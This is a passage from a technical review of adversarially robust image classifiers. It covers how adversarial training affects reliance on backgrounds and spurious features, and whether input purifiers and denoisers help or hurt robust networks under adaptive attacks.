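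The training objective for these networks covers only small changes to real photographs. It does not determine where the boundary between lion and race car should fall in a generated picture far from any of those photographs, so disagreeing with people about such a picture is not a failure of the robustness the networks were trained for. Among the 17 networks, higher accuracy under PGD was not associated with closer agreement with people, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation.

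## Backgrounds and other dataset bias

Silhouettes and scrambled photographs alter the object, but we can also test what a robust network has learned by changing only the background. People mostly photograph otters in water, so ImageNet's pictures link the two. A network that lowers its training loss will use this link, even if it is unintended, because water makes "otter" a better guess.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that bird feeders are visible in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and parts of feeders in another 15%. Four networks label a feeder with no birds as a hummingbird, even when there are bees on it and although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

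The background matters more when the object is harder to recognise. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, used software to fill the holes, and pasted the objects back at different sizes. When the object took up a quarter of the picture, a standard ResNet-50 recognised 65.87% of objects on their own backgrounds and 46.58% on random ones. When it took up a sixteenth, the figures were 38.62% and 8.71%.

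Robust networks might rely more on backgrounds simply because they recognise fewer objects. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training also makes spurious features themselves more useful. They derive this from a linear model and test it on twenty robust ResNets.

### Why an attack can make a spurious feature useful

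The linear model predicts a number $Y$ from jointly Gaussian features $X$. The *core* features determine $Y$, apart from random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The *spurious* features are correlated with the core features but have no effect of their own on $Y$. The prediction is the weighted sum $\langle X, \theta \rangle$, with weights $\theta$. On clean data, the best weights, $\theta^{\text{opt}}$, are zero for every spurious feature.

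Now an attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ to the features, with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. This can shift the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where the norm $q$ is the *dual* of the attack's norm $p$, meaning that $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The attacker can always shift the prediction in the direction that makes the error worse, so the largest squared error on one example is

$$\left(|Y - \langle X, \theta \rangle| + \epsilon \|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

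Averaging this over the data gives the adversarial loss:

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon \|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta - \theta^{\text{opt}})^T \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta^{\text{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Multiplying the standard deviation of a Gaussian error by $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ gives its average absolute value, and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$.

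Without an attack, $\epsilon$ is zero and the loss is just $\sigma_\theta^2$, which $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ minimises. Under attack, training must also keep $\|\theta\|_q$ small, which it can do by spreading the weight over several features.

Suppose one core feature has a weight of 1, and half of that weight moves to a spurious feature that closely follows it. The L2 norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71, but their L1 norm stays at 1. Training against L2 attacks favors this split because L2 is its own dual. Training against L-infinity attacks does not, because the dual of L-infinity is L1, which the split leaves unchanged while making the prediction less accurate.

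This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. A feature with three times the range needs only a third of the weight to contribute as much, so the weights become 1/2 and 1/6 and their L1 norm drops to 0.67. The table applies the formula to this invented example, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features, a core feature with variance 1, $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.5 in every norm.

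| Loss | Core feature only | Equal split | Equal split, spurious feature at three times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| L-infinity attack | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| L2 attack | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| L1 attack | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

An L2 or L1 attacker has to divide one perturbation budget among all the features, so each extra feature leaves less for the others. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so extra features protect the model only if a change of that size hardly affects them.

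Backgrounds could well be features of that kind, since turning water into grass requires changing pixel values by far more than 4/255. But nobody has a good way to measure the scale of a background in a photograph. The theory therefore makes a firm prediction only for L2 training, because its prediction for L-infinity training depends on that scale.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their analysis. They treat core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, but in a photograph the two can be entangled, as when an object's colour is spurious. Their formula also describes the expected loss, which assumes unlimited training data.

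The comparison is also unrealistic because standard training in this linear model puts no weight on spurious features, so adversarial training can't reduce it. Real standard networks do use backgrounds. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, start from a linear classifier that already relies on a spurious feature. They perturb the training data against this classifier and train a second one on the result. L-infinity perturbations sometimes made the second classifier better on data without the spurious link, either when the link was only moderately strong or when the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one. With a strong link and an easier spurious feature, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations did harm. Their experiments used synthetic data with two features, so they show that these effects are possible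 but not whether they occur on ImageNet.

### Twenty ResNets on changed backgrounds

Salman and colleagues trained the twenty networks, all ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, on ImageNet for 90 epochs with three PGD steps. They trained ten against L2 attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and ten against L-infinity attacks, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The two groups roughly match in clean accuracy. For example, a ResNet-50 reaches 62.83% when trained with an L2 budget of 3 and 63.86% with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

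| Benchmark | What changes | L2 networks | L-infinity networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Objects move to backgrounds from random classes | Larger loss than the standard network in 9 of 10 | Larger loss in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Land birds appear over water, and water birds over land | Larger loss in 10 of 10 | Larger loss in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10, ten classes | Noise covers either the object or the background | Relative sensitivity to the object falls as the budget rises | It falls here too |
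| Salient ImageNet-1M, 1,000 classes | Noise covers either the core region or the rest | Relative sensitivity to the core region falls as the budget rises | No such fall |
| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed in people's homes | Larger loss than clean accuracy would suggest | The same |

ImageNet-9 sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. In one version the background comes from another photograph of the same class, and in the other from a random class. The difference in a model's accuracy between the two versions is the *background gap*. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so odd-looking edges alone don't explain the gap.

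The L2 networks behave as the theory predicts. The L-infinity result, five out of ten, is about what we would expect if adversarial training had no effect. Since robust networks have less accuracy to lose, Moayeri and colleagues also report the gap as a share of accuracy on same-class backgrounds. With random backgrounds, the standard ResNet-50 loses 9.7% of that accuracy, and the L2 ResNet-50 with budget 5 loses 18.9%.

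That network correctly classifies only 56.13% of clean ImageNet photographs, against 75.80% for the standard one. Fatima and colleagues showed with small objects that the background matters much more when the object is hard to recognise. Some of the increase could therefore come from the network recognising objects less well. Comparing it with standard networks of equally low accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

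The pattern for L2 training also holds beyond the two main architectures. A wider ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its standard counterpart's, and five other convolutional networks trained with an L2 budget of 3 also relied more on backgrounds. But some of the wide networks trained against L-infinity attacks had smaller gaps than the standard one. Moayeri and colleagues note that their theory can't explain this reduction, though Wang, Pan and Wang's later analysis shows how it could arise.

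Networks can avoid a large background gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that a transformer that masks out backgrounds has a gap of only 2.4 points, smaller than those of larger standard networks.

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto scenery from another. In training, 95% of the birds are on the expected background, and in testing only half are. Moayeri and colleagues kept the robust networks fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell land birds from water birds. Their result therefore shows how readily a simple classifier can pick up the background from the networks' features, but not how much the original 1,000-class networks used it.

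The two noise tests compare the accuracy lost when noise covers the object with the accuracy lost when it covers the rest of the picture. L2 training lowered the relative importance of the object in both datasets, while L-infinity training did so only in RIVAL10. The proposed explanation is the scale of the features. With ten very different classes, as in RIVAL10, an attacker would have to change a background a lot to make it suggest another class. With 1,000 classes, many of them photographed in similar places, a much smaller change may be enough, so relying on the background would protect a model less. This explanation fits the linear model, but it is a conjecture because the experiments don't measure the scale of either feature.

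### Household photographs

The images in ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are collages. ObjectNet instead consists of real photographs of common objects, which paid workers took in their own homes with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet, to account for the lower clean accuracy of robust networks. This ratio was lower for robust networks than for standard ones. The equivalent ratio for ImageNet-C, whose corruptions damage both object and background, was roughly constant across networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that robust networks generalise worse specifically when a spurious correlation is broken.

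This contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because ObjectNet varies the rotation of objects as well as their backgrounds. A chair lying on its side has an unfamiliar outline, and the robust ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues tested relied heavily on shape. Robust networks might therefore do badly on ObjectNet because of the rotations.

Dividing by clean accuracy may not be enough either. ObjectNet is much harder, and a weak network could lose a larger share of its accuracy there however it was trained. Their ImageNet-C figures cover noise, blur and digital corruptions but not weather. On CIFAR-10, a robust network fell furthest behind on fog, even though fog doesn't break the link between an object and its surroundings. ImageNet-9 is better evidence about backgrounds because it changes little else.

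### Fragile features and spurious features

These results seem to conflict with a well-known account of why adversarial examples exist. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks are easy to fool because they rely on *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Later authors wrote that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on spurious features. If this account were complete, adversarial training should make networks rely less on spurious features.

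The conflict mostly disappears once we separate whether a feature belongs to the object from whether a small perturbation can erase it. The fine texture of an otter's fur is part of the object but may be easy to disrupt, while the water around the otter is background but covers much of the picture and is hard to disguise. Adversarial training penalises fragile features in both the object and the background. If it makes the network use the fur less, the network may rely more on the water, even though it has become more robust to small perturbations.

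Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the features they studied may differ from the ones that others blame for adversarial weakness. They also give an example in which a spurious feature improves robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures, making most pictures from five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and trained standard ResNet-18s on them. On test pictures with the same tints, accuracy under attack rose as the tint became more reliable. The tint improved accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it improved accuracy on clean pictures. It raised one colour channel by about 64/255, far more than an attack with a typical L-infinity budget could undo.

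Real backgrounds had a similar effect on ImageNet-9. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks on objects with either same-class or random backgrounds, then tested each network on the same kind of image. The same-class backgrounds nearly always raised accuracy under attack more than clean accuracy. Part of a network's robustness score on ImageNet's own validation photographs, which keep their usual backgrounds, can therefore come from recognising the surroundings.

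### The training set or the training method

Neuhaus and colleagues attribute spurious features mainly to the training set. They searched a robust ResNet-50 for patterns that raise a class's score but don't show the object. People then checked the candidates and confirmed 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For 100 of these features, the researchers collected 75 photographs each that show the feature without the object, such as graffiti without a freight car, and named the dataset Spurious ImageNet.

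Its score measures how well a network can tell these photographs from ones that do contain the class. For example, it estimates how often a network gives a photograph of a hummingbird a higher hummingbird probability than a photograph of a feeder alone. A score of 1 means the network always does so, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean score | Mean score after SpuFix |
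|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, several norms | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50, L2 | 57.9% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Standard ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21K first | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |

Every network trained only on ImageNet misclassifies some of these photographs, including networks that weren't used to find them. Training first on the larger ImageNet-21K reduces these errors, perhaps because it has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus trees. Both facts support the view that the data is the main cause.

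Yet the two robust networks score lowest by a wide margin. This is partly because of how the images were selected. The first robust network supplied the features and was one of four networks that helped choose the photographs, so its mistakes are over-represented. The second took no part, but it is the same kind of network and may make similar mistakes. Low accuracy also lowers the score, because a network that often fails to recognise real hummingbirds will give many of them a low probability.

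The last column suggests that these two effects aren't the whole explanation. SpuFix, a correction by Neuhaus and colleagues, removes what the identified spurious patterns add to a class's score, without retraining the network. It raised the L2 network's score by 0.113 and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, while the standard ResNet-50 gained just 0.009. The correction may suit robust networks best, since the patterns came from one, but the L2 network must have relied on those patterns considerably to gain so much from their removal.

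*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) ranks the existing photographs in each class by how strongly spurious cues appear in them, which avoids collecting new ones. Otters in water, for example, come near the top and otters on land near the bottom. For 357 classes, the paper compares accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs. All 89 networks tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the lowest-ranked photographs.

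Across these networks, accuracy with the cues predicts accuracy without them fairly well. Robust ResNets were furthest below the trend, and CLIP models, which learn from captioned web images, were furthest above it without further training on ImageNet. A sentence in the paper's introduction reverses these two results by mistake. The ranking came from the features of an L2-trained robust ResNet-50, so it may favour the cues that such networks use. But low accuracy alone doesn't explain the result, because the comparison is with the trend.

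The same experiment also supports Neuhaus and colleagues' emphasis on the data. The variance in accuracy loss was 3.1 times as large between classes as between networks, and different networks tended to lose the most accuracy on the same classes. However, robust ResNets were only one of nine groups of networks, so an effect limited to them would change the variance between networks very little. The ratio therefore can't rule out a sizeable effect of adversarial training.

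The two explanations are compatible because the photographs determine which backgrounds predict which classes, and the training method affects how much a network relies on those backgrounds.

### Correcting for backgrounds during adversarial training

Almost all of this evidence on robust networks comes from ResNets and other older convolutional networks, which may treat backgrounds differently from large modern ones.

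*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that train partly on *inverse* adversarial examples, whose perturbations make the network more confident in the right answer. As these perturbations grew stronger, the network's attention moved from the object to the background, so its high confidence in the right class came partly from the background. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this during training, in an experiment that included a vision transformer.

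Suppressing every background isn't a good remedy. Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs in each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell clearly for some classes, but for others it barely changed or even rose. Their earlier method, DHAT, had treated all backgrounds as harmful. It computes the class scores $z_B$ that the background produces alone and subtracts them from the scores $z$ for the whole picture, which serve as a target in training. The new method, HICAT, subtracts a variable share:

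$$z^* = z - w\, z_B, \qquad w = \frac{1 - g}{2}$$

A small extra network estimates $g$, which runs from −1 for a misleading background to 1 for a helpful one. The method subtracts the background's scores completely when $g$ is −1 and leaves them in when $g$ is 1.

| ImageNet, Wide ResNet-28-10, L-infinity at 4/255 | Clean | AutoAttack | Gap between training and test photographs under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
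| UIAT, no background correction | 62.64% | 40.18% | 14.68 points |
| DHAT, full subtraction | 65.90% | 41.70% | 9.53 points |
| HICAT, variable subtraction | 67.12% | 42.85% | 8.72 points |

For the transformer, ViT-B/16, HICAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from DHAT's 48.91% to 50.24%. The paper gives the budget as 8/255, but 4/255 is more likely, because even Singh and colleagues' much stronger ConvNeXt-B reached only 33.2% at 8/255.

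The gap in accuracy between training and test photographs was about six points smaller with HICAT than with UIAT, while accuracy under AutoAttack was less than three points higher. If the correction works as intended, some of the apparent overfitting to the training photographs is reliance on their backgrounds.

The formula behind $g$ can't reliably separate helpful backgrounds from misleading ones, though, so HICAT's lead over DHAT may have another cause. To produce training targets for the small network, Luo and colleagues compare a classifier's confidence in the right class on the whole photograph with its confidence on a copy where noise replaces the object. Because of the way they normalise the difference, the target is close to 1 whenever the whole photograph gives higher confidence, even by a little. If the classifier is 90% confident about a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder,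 the target is nearly the same whether the feeder alone gives 10% confidence or 89%.

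## Preprocessing the input of a robust model

Adding a second defence to a robust model can make it less robust. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine published defences that do extra computation on every test picture, all on CIFAR-10. Four of them lowered the robust accuracy of the network they were supposed to protect, although the original papers had reported gains. These are the results under L-infinity attacks at 8/255:

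| Defence | What it changes | Network alone | With the defence, as first reported | With the defence, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | The network's features | 53.9% | 57.8% | 52.2% |
| HD | The picture | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% |
| AID-Purifier | The picture | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% |
| Contrastive purification | The picture | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

SODEF adapts the model by passing the network's features through a differential equation whose stable points should pull slightly disturbed features back into place. The other three purify the input by making small changes to the pixel values before classification. HD searches for the changes that most raise the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that a wrong prediction is easier to change than a right one. AID-Purifier uses a second network to estimate how likely a picture is to contain a perturbation, and changes the picture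 until that estimate is low. Contrastive purification uses a network trained to match different views of the same picture, and changes the picture until its views match better.

The original papers mostly computed their attacks on the robust network alone and then fed the attacked pictures to the full defence. Such an attack doesn't account for the defence, so a small change to the picture may undo the attack. Some of the tests also misused AutoAttack, which by default returns the clean picture whenever it fails to fool the network or the network was already wrong. A robust network resists it on about half of the pictures, so most of the "attacked" pictures in these tests were clean. SODEF scored 60.9% when Croce and colleagues tested it this way, but 52.2% when they used Auto-PGD and kept every perturbed picture, successful or not.

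They attacked each purifier and the model behind it as one system. Computing a gradient through dozens of optimisation steps is difficult, but an attacker can approximate it. The attacker runs the purifier in full, computes the gradient at the purified picture, and applies it to the original picture as if the purifier had changed nothing. If the purifier uses random numbers, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs.

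Most of the four losses are small, and three of the re-tests used 1,000 images, so one percentage point is ten images. HD lowered the accuracy of one robust network but barely changed that of two others. The re-test of contrastive purification used batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence. AID-Purifier shows the clearest loss, and it also lowered the accuracy of a robust CIFAR-100 network by about five points.

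### Rescued and broken images

Preprocessing can correct some of a model's errors and introduce others. The net change in the number of correct predictions is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced.

Suppose we attack 1,000 images and then preprocess them. For both models, the preprocessing corrects 10% of the predictions that are wrong only because of the attack, and makes 10% of the predictions that are still right wrong. All the numbers here are invented.

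| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 760 | 750 |
| Right under attack | 10 | 550 |
| Wrong only because of the attack | 750 | 200 |
| Rescued by preprocessing | 75 | 20 |
| Broken by preprocessing | 1 | 55 |
| Net change | +74 | −35 |

The standard model has almost no correct answers that preprocessing could spoil, while the robust model has 550, and only 200 images that preprocessing could recover. To keep the robust model's accuracy from falling, preprocessing would have to recover images at 2.75 times the rate at which it spoils correct answers. Preprocessing that affects both models in the same way can therefore help one and hurt the other, so a loss of robust accuracy is weak evidence that a model has overfitted to PGD noise.

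The other five defences in the re-test fit this pattern. Four of them protected networks with little or no robustness (0% to 7.7% robust accuracy), and all four helped at least a little. The best one raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, although its original paper had reported 69.7%.

The remaining defence changes each picture to make the network more confident in its first answer. This almost never changes the answer, so it corrects almost no errors and introduces almost none. The original paper still reported 79.2% accuracy against PGD, because very high confidence leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Under an attack that uses only the predicted label, the network's accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

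The calculation assumes a fixed attack. But an attacker who knows about the preprocessing can compute a new perturbation, so an image may also be misclassified because the preprocessing introduced a new weakness.

### Attacks computed without the preprocessing

In *Corrupting Data to Remove Deceptive Perturbation*, Le, Walker and colleagues (2022) added random noise to attacked images and then passed them through four denoising networks in a row. The denoisers, called SARGANs, were trained to restore clean images from noisy ones, without any adversarial examples. The attack did not account for the denoisers. Each test used 10,000 images, so we can convert the accuracies of the PGD-trained networks into counts.

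| Dataset | Right when clean | Right under attack | Wrong only because of the attack | Right after denoising | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,841 | 9,555 | 286 | 9,301 | −254 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7,688 | 6,743 | 945 | 7,006 | +263 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,863 | 3,443 | 5,420 | 5,894 | +2,451 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6,108 | 1,203 | 4,905 | 3,650 | +2,447 |

(The fourth column assumes that the attack never corrects a wrong answer.)

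Denoising hurt only on MNIST, where the network had the fewest errors to correct. It must have caused errors on at least 254 images there, or 2.7% of those the network still classified correctly without it. The large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are weaker evidence about robust models than they seem, because the networks that gained most were only weakly robust and had nearly as much to gain as a standard model. The CIFAR-10 network scored only 34.4% at a perturbation budget of about 2.6/255, whereas the L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein used scored 48.1% at 8/255.

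AID-Purifier shows how much depends on what the attacker takes into account. Croce and colleagues tested it both ways:

| Dataset | Network alone | With purifier, attack on the network alone | With purifier, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the purifier improves robustness to an attack computed without it but reduces robustness to one that takes it into account. The SVHN network becomes more robust to both attacks, but it was not very robust to begin with. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% on SVHN.

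### Random resizing in a contest

A contest at the 2017 NIPS conference asked teams to defend ImageNet classifiers against attacks from other teams, who couldn't see the defences. The defence that came second resized each picture by a small random amount and padded it at a random position, then passed it to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. It averaged the model's predictions over 30 random versions of the picture.

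Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, tested this defence and the same network without it on 1,000 pictures similar to ImageNet's. They were preparing for the following year's contest, which allowed perturbations of up to 32/255. Their results, converted from error rates to accuracies, were:

| Pictures | Network alone | With random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Single-step attack, computed on a different network | 84.8% | 85.4% |
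| Seven-step attack, computed on eight networks including this one | 1.5% | 28.5% |
| Perturbations from a network trained to produce them | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Resizing added 270 correct answers under the seven-step attack, where the network got only 15 right without it. It added only six under the single-step attack and six on clean pictures. So it did no harm where the network already got many answers right, probably because the designers kept the resizing small to protect clean accuracy. Averaging over 30 versions may also have helped.

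This network is a poor substitute for a PGD-trained one. Its adversarial training used single-step perturbations, some of them computed on other networks. The seven-step attack defeated it almost completely, so in that test it was about as vulnerable as a standard model. The clean accuracies are also unusually high, because the contest's organisers used existing ImageNet classifiers to choose the labels before checking them by hand.

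Sharma and colleagues also tried much harsher preprocessing. They kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, which leaves four brightness levels per colour channel, and passed the result to five adversarially trained networks. This scored 89.3% on clean pictures and 39.6% under the seven-step attack. Dropping the lower bits can't reliably remove the perturbation, although they expected it to. Each level covers 64 pixel values, so a change of 32 moves about half of evenly spread values into the next level, where rounding doubles the change to 64. The comparison with Inception-ResNet-v2 also mixes the effect of dropping bits with that of using five networks.

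### Denoisers that enlarge the perturbation

A denoiser called HGD won the 2017 contest. It learns to remove perturbations by comparing the classifier's outputs on the denoised and the clean picture. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, put HGD and two other denoisers in front of robust ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, and gave the attacker full access to both the denoiser and the classifier. For a classifier with plain PGD training, they found:

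| Denoiser | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 43.3% |
| APE-G | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% |

The denoisers hardly affected clean accuracy but removed between 37% and 82% of the robust accuracy. If they had blurred away important detail or produced images unlike those the classifier was trained on, clean accuracy should have fallen too.

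The denoisers made the perturbation about two and a half times as large instead of removing it. Zhou and colleagues measured an average L1 distance of 7.51 between attacked pictures and their clean originals before denoising, and 18.68 afterwards. A denoiser is itself a neural network, and these were not adversarially trained against attacks on the whole system. An attacker can use a small perturbation to make the denoiser produce a much larger one, which may exceed any the classifier was trained on.

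Retraining the denoisers on attacks against the whole system recovered part of the lost robustness. Zhou and colleagues then designed JATP, a denoiser also trained to keep the classifier's features stable under attack. A classifier trained with TRADES scored 44.10% under AutoAttack on its own, 43.25% with JATP in front of it, and 16 to 19% with the other three denoisers. JATP avoided nearly all of the harm that the other denoisers caused, but it did not make the classifier more robust.

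Purifiers based on diffusion models look stronger, but tests have often overstated their robustness. DiffPure adds random noise to a picture, then removes both the noise and the perturbation with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) list 71.29% accuracy under AutoAttack for DiffPure with a large CIFAR-10 classifier, higher than the adversarially trained networks they compare it with. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) report only 42.20% for DiffPure with a classifier of the same size. Their attack uses exact gradients through the diffusion process, takes 200 PGD steps and averages each gradient over 20 random runs.

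Dou and colleagues explain that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers because it doesn't get useful gradients from them. Their own best purifier scores 75.83% under AutoAttack but 62.13% under a stronger attack. An adversarially trained network in their comparison scores 63.35% under AutoAttack, so the purifier's lead of more than 12 points under that attack may not be real. They placed these purifiers in front of ordinary classifiers, so we can't tell from the results how a purifier would affect a robust one.

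### Lost detail and unfamiliar pictures

Preprocessing can remove detail that a classifier needs. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) applied 19 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur and JPEG compression, as defences for a traffic-sign classifier. Stronger settings clearly lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked signs. They argue that preprocessing can't disrupt the perturbation without also damaging the image. However, the networks tested were not adversarially trained.

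Robust networks seem to need fine detail less than standard ones do. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, JPEG compression and Gaussian blur each lowered the standard network's clean accuracy by about 20 points and the robust network's by at most about five. On clean Fashion-MNIST pictures, Le and colleagues' four denoisers lowered the standard network's accuracy by 5.3 points and the PGD-trained network's by only 0.8. Lost detail can explain part of a fall in robust accuracy, since a robust network under attack may be close to changing its prediction on many pictures. But it can't explain why a robust network would lose more accuracy than a standard one on clean pictures, because the robust networks lost less in these tests.

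Preprocessing may also produce pictures unlike those in the training set, even when it keeps most of the detail. Resolution gives some evidence on this for ImageNet. Singh and colleagues trained their networks on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and then tested them at other sizes without any retraining. These are the AutoAttack results for their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem:

| Test resolution | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
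|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 64.6% | 53.0% | 41.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 (as in training) | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 67.9% | 57.3% | 44.4% | 31.0% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 68.6% | 57.2% | 44.5% | 29.8% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 68.4% | 56.6% | 43.0% | 27.9% |

Moderately increasing the resolution improved robustness, even though it gave the attacker more pixel values to change. The limit on the change to each value is the same at every size, and a 256 by 256 image has 31% more values than a 224 by 224 one. All eight networks that Singh and colleagues examined were most robust at either 256 or 288, gaining 0.2 to 2.2 points at 4/255 over the training resolution.

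Most of this gain comes from better recognition. At 4/255, the ConvNeXt-B keeps 73.9% of its correct answers at the training resolution and 74.5% at 256, so its resistance to the attack hardly changes. At 8/255, it keeps 40.1% at the training resolution but only 36.1% at 320, where the picture has twice as many values and the larger attack outweighs the better recognition.

Here the images are resized before the attack, so resizing can't remove a perturbation. The results do show that a robust ImageNet model can handle images of a size it never trained on, and that a change in the input isn't harmful merely because it is new. Object size may explain why larger images help. Training normally enlarges random crops, so objects tend to look bigger in training than in testing, and a higher test resolution partly corrects this mismatch. The worse result at 192 is consistent with both this explanation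 and a loss of detail.

The benefit of higher resolution depends partly on how the attack budget is set. A fixed L2 budget spread over more pixels changes each pixel less. When Singh and colleagues raised the L2 budget with the resolution to keep the budget per pixel constant, the gains were marginal.

### Does the network need the noise?

If Xie and Yuille's two-distribution hypothesis is right, a robust network may be tuned to PGD images, and preprocessing could hurt it by removing the noise.

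But robust models do better on clean images than on attacked ones. A perfect purifier would restore every attacked image to its clean version, raising the accuracy of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B at 4/255 by almost 20 points. Even Xie and Yuille's network trained only on PGD images, the one most likely to depend on them, did about ten points better on clean images than under their shortest attack. Removing the perturbation therefore can't cause the harm, at least on average, so the harm must come from what the purifier leaves behind or adds.

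AID-Purifier and the SARGAN denoisers usually raised the accuracy of PGD-trained networks when the attack ignored the preprocessing. This suggests that the networks don't need PGD noise, because preprocessing should have lowered their accuracy if they did.

A weaker version of the idea is still possible. A purifier could remove part of the perturbation and leave a picture that resembles neither the clean images nor the PGD images, and a classifier tuned to PGD images might then do worse than it would after some retraining. Either the purifier or the classifier could be trained to suit the other. Lin and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and trained the purifier to lower the classifier's loss on attacked pictures. With one purifier, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 44.73% to 59.18%, and with another from 59.57% to 72.85%. This shows that a generic purifier can suit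 a classifier badly, but the training also made the purifier harder to attack, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Noise that the network already ignores

Purification may also have little to offer because a robust network already does some denoising itself, for example through smooth filters in its first layer. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, tested this combination on common corruptions, which involve no attacker. Their purifier, ScoreAG, uses a diffusion model to generate a new picture from random noise while steering it towards the damaged one. They compared it with DiffPure on one standard and six robust CIFAR-10 classifiers:

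| Classifier | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Change with DiffPure | Change with ScoreAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | +6.3 | +7.9 |
| Four trained under L-infinity | 81.4% to 83.9% | +0.3 to +0.9 | +0.2 to +0.6 |
| Smaller network trained under L2 | 88.0% | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| Larger network trained under L2 | 89.2% | −2.1 | +0.6 |

ScoreAG improved every classifier, but it improved the standard one at least ten times as much as any robust one. DiffPure slightly improved the L-infinity networks and made both L2 networks worse. Kollovieh and colleagues conclude that purification adds little to a robust classifier.

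The L2 networks were already the most accurate on corrupted pictures and had the least accuracy to recover. The larger one scores 95.5% on clean pictures and 89.2% on corrupted ones, so corruption lowered its accuracy by only about six points. DiffPure also damages pictures itself. A standard classifier in the same paper scored 89.0% on clean pictures that had gone through DiffPure, so the larger L2 network was unlikely to rise much above 89.2% on corrupted ones.

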